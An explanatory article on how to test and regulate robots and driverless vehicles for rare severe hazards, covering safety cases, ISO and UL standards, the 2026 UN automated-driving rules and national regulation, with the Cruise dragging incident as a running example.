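Waymo compares its vehicles with human drivers using hundreds of millions of miles of driving and police records of what people do on the same streets. Other robots have much less data, and that data can mislead. Suppose a manufacturer's mowers run for a million hours without injuring anyone, but a person is on the lawn for only 1 percent of that time. By the 3/*n* rule, the full record seems to rule out injury rates above one per 333,000 hours. But hours on an empty lawn provide little evidence about the danger to a child. The relevant record is the 10,000 hours with a person present, which rules out only rates above one per 3,300 of those hours.

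Even the unit of risk is unclear. A care robot's risk could be measured per hour, per lift or per patient, and a developer who chooses the unit after seeing the results can usually find one that makes the robot look safe. Human benchmarks are also incomplete, because nobody collects reports of every minor accident, such as a carer bumping a patient's elbow on a door frame.

Engineers use the rules of the road, which people mostly follow, to predict behaviour and to decide who was at fault. Hospital corridors have no equivalent rules, so if a delivery robot and a person with a walking frame meet in a doorway, the developer has to invent a rule for who gives way and then test the robot against that same rule. Importance sampling also needs a model of what people ordinarily do. Developers can base that model on recorded traffic for cars, but they have nothing comparable for living rooms.

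A robotaxi's task is nearly always to take someone from one place to another. A general-purpose humanoid might have 50 tasks, 200 objects to handle and 30 rooms to work in, which makes 300,000 combinations even without counting the people who might be present. Most will be harmless, but a developer has to look at how they differ to tell which ones are. Carrying a pan of oil may involve almost the same movements as carrying a pillow, but it is more dangerous.

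A car can treat any contact with a pedestrian as a reason to stop, but a robot that works in close contact with people can't. A care robot, for example, has to touch a patient to help them out of bed. It has to distinguish the expected pressure of a shoulder from that of a hand caught in the sling, and its tests should include both at the same force.

Some of the road methods still work. The post-collision tests, such as giving the robot the wrong location for a contact or putting a dummy under it or in its grip, need no traffic data and cost less with a mower than with a car.

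### Dividing a rail yard into small parts

One way to handle a large operating domain is to validate a very small part of it first. Schäfer and Cichon, in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, did this for a shunting locomotive, which moves wagons around a rail yard. They simulated part of the Munich North yard, where the locomotive's only task was to leave a dead-end track when the signal allowed, pass through a set of switches, and stop on track 112. The weather was always sunny, and the time was always between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m.

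The locomotive's route was split into four parts, with a new part starting wherever something new appeared, such as another track joining. Plain cubes with edges from half a metre to three metres replaced a list of possible obstacles such as rabbits, people and fallen branches. The locomotive's software only checks whether its lidar detects something in the way, so what the object is shouldn't matter. Each of eight situations was run once without a cube and once with each of six cube sizes, making 56 runs.

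In the parts with switches, the locomotive stopped for cubes smaller than two metres on its own track. Detection became intermittent at two metres, and the locomotive missed larger cubes, including one about as big as a freight wagon. The software groups nearby lidar points into objects, and its default settings didn't group the points from a large surface. These failures were surprising for such an easy domain, and a tester relying on intuition would probably have concentrated on small obstacles and assumed that the locomotive would detect a wagon.

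The locomotive also stopped for cubes on the next track because its coarse map led the software to place them in the locomotive's path. The map described the 1.5-kilometre route with only 27 points. If these were evenly spaced, they were about 58 metres apart, and on a curve with a radius of 200 metres, a straight line between two of them would be off by about two metres in the middle.

The locomotive that Schäfer and Cichon tested drove into track 112 and kept going because nobody had written the function that should have stopped it there. They could find this fault without an obstacle on the track because they had specified exactly where the job ended.

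The method's main advantage is that engineers can count what they have covered. Adding night and dusk, and three more kinds of weather, would bring the 56 runs to 672, which is still manageable. But the cubes leave out some of the worst cases. A person lying between the rails may be only 30 centimetres high, lower than the smallest cube, and, unlike a cube, could get caught under the locomotive. Passing all four parts also wouldn't prove that the locomotive can handle a problem that begins in one part and ends in the next.

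### Searching for layouts that trap a robot

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* takes the opposite approach and searches for failures across the whole domain. Two language models running on a laptop produce the obstacle layouts. One writes them, the other criticises them, and the first then revises them. If the robot does badly in the simulator, for example by succeeding in 45 or fewer of 50 attempts, the software prompts the models for similar layouts. Otherwise it prompts them for something new.

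The robot had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in order, using a seven-beam lidar with no view to the rear. It had learned to navigate over 15 million training scenarios. The researchers, at the University of York, compared the generated layouts with two sets of random ones, using 512 layouts of each kind and 50 runs per layout. The robot completed 82.0 and 79.6 percent of the runs in the two random sets, but it succeeded less often and collided more in the generated layouts.

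Part of that difference may arise because the models usually chose the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, while the random layouts often had fewer of both. A comparison with random layouts that always used the maximum would show how much the models' arrangements added. Some model-generated layouts also had more than ten obstacles, which the instructions forbade, so any failures in them happened outside the robot's stated domain. The model-generated obstacles clustered in certain places, leaving more of the room untested than the random ones did. The researchers sensibly recommend using both methods.

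The worst layouts are still informative. In one, a dense cluster of obstacles surrounded the starting point, and the robot had 144 collisions and ran out of time twice in 50 runs. The models revised the layout to leave a clearer way out. Collisions fell to 89, but the robot ran out of time in 15 runs. Judged by collisions alone, the new layout would have seemed easier, although the robot got stuck more often.

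The robot doesn't detect when it is boxed in. It either keeps trying until time runs out or pushes an obstacle out of the way. None of the obstacles in these tests was a person. In training, the robot lost one point for a collision and gained one for reaching the right tile, so pushing through once could still raise its score if that opened the way to two or more tiles. Before a robot like this works near people, its developers should box it in with a dummy as one of the walls, and pass it only if it stops pushing and calls for help.

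## What evidence do standards and regulators require?

A developer can park a robotaxi over a dummy and check that the wheels stay still, but someone else has to decide whether that evidence is enough. Standards bodies and regulators increasingly ask for such evidence as part of a safety case. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2024), a draft of the specification ISO/TS 5083, requires the safety case's argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

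### A safety case for one severe event

A safety case splits a claim into smaller claims until there is evidence for each one. It also lists the argument's assumptions and the indicators that would show an assumption to be false.

The claim "the vehicle will not move with a person beneath it" is too strong, because a car in the path of a train may have to move. The developer should write that exception into the claim and argue for it separately. The rest of the safety case might look like the following invented example.

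| Claim or assumption | Evidence | Sign that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The car registers every contact with a person | Dummy impacts down to walking pace | A passenger or bystander reports a contact that the log lacks |
| After such a contact, the car holds still even if it has the location wrong | Simulations with false impact locations, dummies under a parked car | Any wheel movement between contact and release |
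| Nobody releases the car until someone has looked underneath | Unannounced drills for remote staff | A release with no check at the scene |
| Assumption: a person ends up beneath a car once in 100 million miles | Collision and hospital records | Five cases in a year |
| Assumption: the tests still apply to the current software | Repeat tests after each relevant change | A release that skipped them |

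Cruise's rule for pulling over depended on the software correctly identifying which part of the car had hit someone. A table like this would have listed that dependency in its own row, and a reviewer could have asked for evidence that the software could do it. But a reviewer might not ask, and the people writing a safety case usually want to release the car.

The value in the fourth row can determine whether the cars meet the developer's limit, and this is easy to overlook. Suppose the limit is one movement over a trapped person per billion miles. If people end up beneath the cars once every 100 million miles, the cars can fail to hold still in one case out of ten and still meet the limit, and about 30 dummy placements without a failure would support that failure rate. If it happens once every 10 million miles, the same cars would move over trapped people at ten times the limit. Cruise estimated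 that its collision could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

A harder test makes the safety case depend less on the guessed frequency. A developer that completes 790 placements without a failure can claim a failure rate below one in 260, if the placements resemble real collisions. A rate that low would keep the cars within the limit at either frequency.

The threshold of five cases suits a fleet that drives 180 million miles a year. If the assumption is right, the fleet should average 1.8 cases a year, and the chance of five or more in a year is under 4 percent. If the true frequency is ten times higher, the fleet will almost certainly reach five. But each case is a person under a car, so the developer needs the other indicators to give a warning sooner.

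### What the two voluntary standards ask for

UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, is a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Koopman led the drafting. Developers who follow it write a safety case that addresses each topic on a long list, including departures from the ODD, or explains why the topic doesn't apply. They also choose "safety performance indicators", measurements tied to particular claims, which are the source of the table's last column. These indicators are the standard's main way of dealing with unknown hazards, because surprises after release count as evidence against the safety case. UL 4600 doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe how a vehicle should behave after a collision.

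The ISO draft covers systems that drive without continuous human supervision, whether or not a person has to be ready to take over. A note in its definitions includes "post-incident behaviour" among the capabilities a system needs for safety, so a developer's safety argument must also cover what the system does after an impact. Under another note, the validation environment doesn't have to match the operational design domain (ODD), so a developer can validate what its car does in a flood even if the ODD excludes floods.

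The draft's definition of "reasonably foreseeable" is less helpful for rare events. An event qualifies if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The Cruise collision did not have a measurable rate until three weeks after it happened. Whether it had a credible rate beforehand depends on how broadly the engineers describe the collision.

The draft also exempts any system already in operation or under development when ISO publishes it. Such exemptions are common in new standards, but this one means that the robotaxis with the most exposure would not have to follow the standard.

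### The United Nations rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two rules on automated driving with largely the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The parallel global technical regulation (GTR) also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes both legal routes.

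A manufacturer needs a safety management system, a set of company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. It also needs a safety case, a data recorder, a way to monitor and report what happens in service, and evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on these processes than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a meeting report in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

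The January 2026 draft of the GTR was stricter about collisions than this might suggest. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most of the US car industry, quotes several of the draft's clauses in comments to NHTSA. One reads "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions". Another includes "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent", such as a police officer, among the requirements after a collision.

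Under the second clause, the Cruise robotaxi would have had to stay where it first stopped. The clause also seems to conflict with Waymo's practice of pulling over after a detected collision, unless "remaining" applies only once the car has reached the place it chose. Later published amendments mostly concern brackets, numbering, fallback and data recording, so the clause is probably in the adopted text.

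The Alliance objects that the clause seems to depend on emergency crews being close by, when they may take a long time to arrive. The objection is fair for a scraped bumper on an empty road. It is weaker when a pedestrian has disappeared from view, because a long delay is then a reason to send help sooner. However, the quoted wording has no exception for railway tracks, so a car that followed it literally could stay stopped on one as a train approached.

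The first clause would have given the woman in San Francisco less protection, because a manufacturer could argue that the Nissan caused the collision and the robotaxi merely failed to avoid its consequences. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists an SAE proposal that would require manufacturers to analyse the root cause of crashes during approval tests. If the ADS played a role, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it has dealt with the causes.

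### Leaving the domain and coming to a stop

The draft requires manufacturers to manage the boundary of the ODD, including by stopping the vehicle where necessary. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) clarifies that after leaving the ODD, any system must aim for a safe location where stopping is legal, whether or not it has a human to fall back on. Proposed guidance from the European Commission would let assessors run their own confirmatory tests within the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. Tests outside the ODD are valuable for a car with a narrow one, but assessors would learn more about a car with few exclusions, such as Waymo's, by testing it in unusual scenes inside its ODD.

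The UN drafters have also renamed the stopped state from "minimal risk condition" to "mitigated risk condition", keeping the abbreviation MRC. In May 2026, they were still replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" in the tables with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" means only that the risk is lower than it would have been, which partly addresses Bryant Walker Smith's complaint that the old term implied more safety than it required.

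The new name doesn't specify where the vehicle should stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance that the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and perhaps its hazard lights. It may be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking space. The regulation itself doesn't specify the process or the end state.

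Manufacturers must report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one is necessary. SAE points out that this requirement doesn't cover stopping in an unsafe place, which the regulation doesn't define, or a conflict on the way to a stop. A near miss with a person while a vehicle is pulling over could therefore go unreported under this requirement.

The data recorder should help, because late amendments to the GTR require it to keep images from seven seconds before a recorded event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If first contact had counted as the event, such a recorder would have captured about five of the seven seconds for which the Cruise car moved with the woman underneath. That would have been enough to reveal the dragging, but the recording would have ended before the car's final stop and the rescue.

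The drafting group has left remote assistance, among other topics, for later. This is a serious omission, because a remote agent's wrong answer led a Waymo to drive past a school bus in January 2026. In the request for its next mandate, the group expects at least two rounds of amendments to Regulation No. 185 and to the GTR, now numbered 26 according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### When the rules take effect

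Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) sent the text to the countries party to the underlying 1958 agreement. It becomes binding after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it could take effect around 30 January 2027 at the earliest. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a timeline of "roughly one month" in June, which doesn't match this procedure. Countries can also decline to apply the regulation.

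The GTR does not directly bind manufacturers. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to a separate agreement, including the United States, is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of the GTR. A country that decides it can't do so must explain why in writing.

Some governments already have their own rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) established an approval procedure for fully automated vehicles in the EU.

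In the United Kingdom, the UN rules will probably inform technical approval, while the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds authorisation, operator licensing and oversight of vehicles in use. Much of the secondary legislation is still to come (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). The Act also provides for official inspectors to investigate incidents without assigning blame, and makes it an offence for a company to give false or misleading safety information. This offence addresses conduct like Cruise's in its first reports to NHTSA.

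China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a car that needs no human fallback must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. But a car with someone underneath it may have no failure. If the full standard has no separate rule for contact with a person, a manufacturer could comply with this rule by building a car that pulls over to the roadside by default, as Cruise did.

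### The United States: release first, investigate later

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA doesn't approve vehicles before sale. The standards cover features such as brakes and stability control, but none yet specifies how an automated system must drive. In January 2025, NHTSA wrote that "the data, methods, and metrics" for such a standard "do not yet exist". Early in 2026, it asked which existing requirements impede new technology. Removing those requirements may make it easier to build a car without a steering wheel, but it wouldn't provide evidence of how the car behaves after it hits someone.

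Federal regulators therefore get most of their evidence after release. Under a standing order from 2021, companies must report certain crashes, and since June 2025 the deadline for the most serious has been five days. NHTSA can then investigate, and a company that finds or accepts a safety defect must recall the vehicles. The Cruise, flood and school-bus recalls showed that this process can quickly change a whole fleet's software. But it begins after something has gone wrong, and it depends on the company's account of events.

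Consumer Reports (2026) wants crash reports to record whether the vehicle was outside its ODD, whether it had started a fallback, and whether remote staff were involved. It also wants companies to report miles driven, since a crash rate can't be calculated from crash counts alone. These additions are sensible, and reports could also include a yes-or-no question about whether the vehicle moved after first contact. Cruise would have had to answer that question the next day.

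The industry is concerned about duplication. The Alliance argues that the GTR's threshold of "medical attention" could cover someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a modern car may need towing because of minor sensor damage. It would rather keep the existing US order's thresholds. Those may be adequate for collisions, but a crash order is the wrong tool, whatever its thresholds, for a car that blocks an ambulance without touching anything.

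States fill some of the gap. In California, the DMV can suspend a driverless permit or restrict where cars operate, as it did with Waymo on freeways. From July 2026, state law also lets emergency officials order a company to keep its fleet out of an area, and the company must pass on the order within two minutes. This deadline and the 30-second limit for answering emergency crews are among the few requirements in this field that anyone can check by timing the company's response.

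Texas has required state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles since May 2026. A company must confirm that its vehicles can reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. It must also supply a plan explaining to first responders how to deal with the vehicles, which is easier than meeting a required response time. Neither state's emergency rules alone would have stopped the Cruise car from moving, because the dragging was over in nine seconds and crews took eight minutes to reach the car.

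### How safe is safe enough?

Regulators use several acceptance tests, and a car can pass one while failing another. An example is the hypothetical fleet discussed earlier, which has Waymo's overall injury record and a flaw that makes a car drag someone once every 100 million miles.

| Test | Result for this fleet | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer serious injuries than human drivers | Passes easily | A good total hides the flaw |
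| No unreasonable risk | Depends on who judges, and probably on how easy the flaw is to fix | No number |
| At most one case per billion miles for each severe hazard (an invented limit) | Fails by a factor of ten | Someone has to list the hazards |

The draft UN rules combine elements of the first two, requiring performance "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver" and freedom from unreasonable risk. A competent and careful driver is a harder standard to meet than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The UK's Act requires safety principles framed around the careful and competent driver and better road safety overall.

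The term "unreasonable risk" is useful because it can cover a rare hazard. A regulator could find it unreasonable to leave a known flaw in place when an update would remove it, even if the fleet's overall safety record is good. But the ISO draft defines the term by "valid societal moral concepts", and two honest assessors could easily disagree about what those concepts allow.

The tests also need very different amounts of evidence. Waymo's human benchmark for serious injury or death is 0.21 per million miles, so by the 3/*n* rule a fleet could show that its rate is lower by driving about 14 million miles without one, which takes a month at Waymo's pace. Showing fewer than one dragging per billion miles would take three billion miles without a dragging, or nearly 17 years at that pace. Driving can't provide the evidence for the third test, so the developer has to combine an estimate of how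 often people end up under cars with direct tests of the vehicle's response.

A regulator would need to limit the total rate of severe events as well as the rate from each hazard. If a fleet has 1,000 kinds of severe hazard, each exactly at a limit of one severe event per billion miles, together they cause one per million miles, nearly five times the human benchmark. Koopman and Widen propose a similar approach, treating safety as a set of constraints.

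### Flexible arguments or fixed pass marks

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the GTR has no single bright-line performance metric. This makes sense because a shuttle in a business park and a truck on a freeway face different hazards, so one test would suit neither. Engineers can also tune a car to any test course they know in advance. Developers can add a new hazard to a safety case within a week of its discovery, while amending a regulation takes years. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) also prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones.

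The drawback is that it is unclear what counts as passing. Consumer Reports and the Alliance disagree on most other points here, but both say that the comparison with a careful human driver lacks objective criteria. Consumer Reports wants criteria that NHTSA can enforce, and it warns that without independent assessment a safety case could become an "unreviewed" self-attestation. The Alliance wants more research first and would meanwhile rely on the absence of unreasonable risk, with manufacturers still certifying their own vehicles. It supports safety cases in principle, but argues that reviewing them before release would delay useful technology and that no country has the expertise to do so in the depth envisaged in the GTR.

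If the Alliance is right that regulators lack the expertise to assess a safety case before release, they will also struggle to assess it after a crash, which weakens the Alliance's own position. The draft GTR does call for independent review. According to the Alliance, however, it doesn't say whether the reviewer must come from outside the company, what qualifications they need, or who is responsible if an approved case turns out to be wrong. An in-house reviewer may know the system better, but an outsider has less to lose by asking why the car is allowed to move after hitting someone.

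A regulator could combine flexible and fixed requirements by accepting a safety case for the whole system and setting pass marks for a few severe hazards that every road vehicle shares. One good candidate is a test that involves parking a car over a dummy, sending it a collision signal and checking whether the wheels move. The test works with any sensor or software, is repeatable and gives a clear result. It also measures the vehicle's performance, which answers the Alliance's legal objection that US safety standards can't consist of documents.

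Developers would learn to pass the test, as they do every published test. The assessor could make this harder by varying the dummy's position and the reported point of impact. Even a car built only to pass would stay still with a person underneath it in the cases the test covers, unlike the Cruise robotaxi, which moved.
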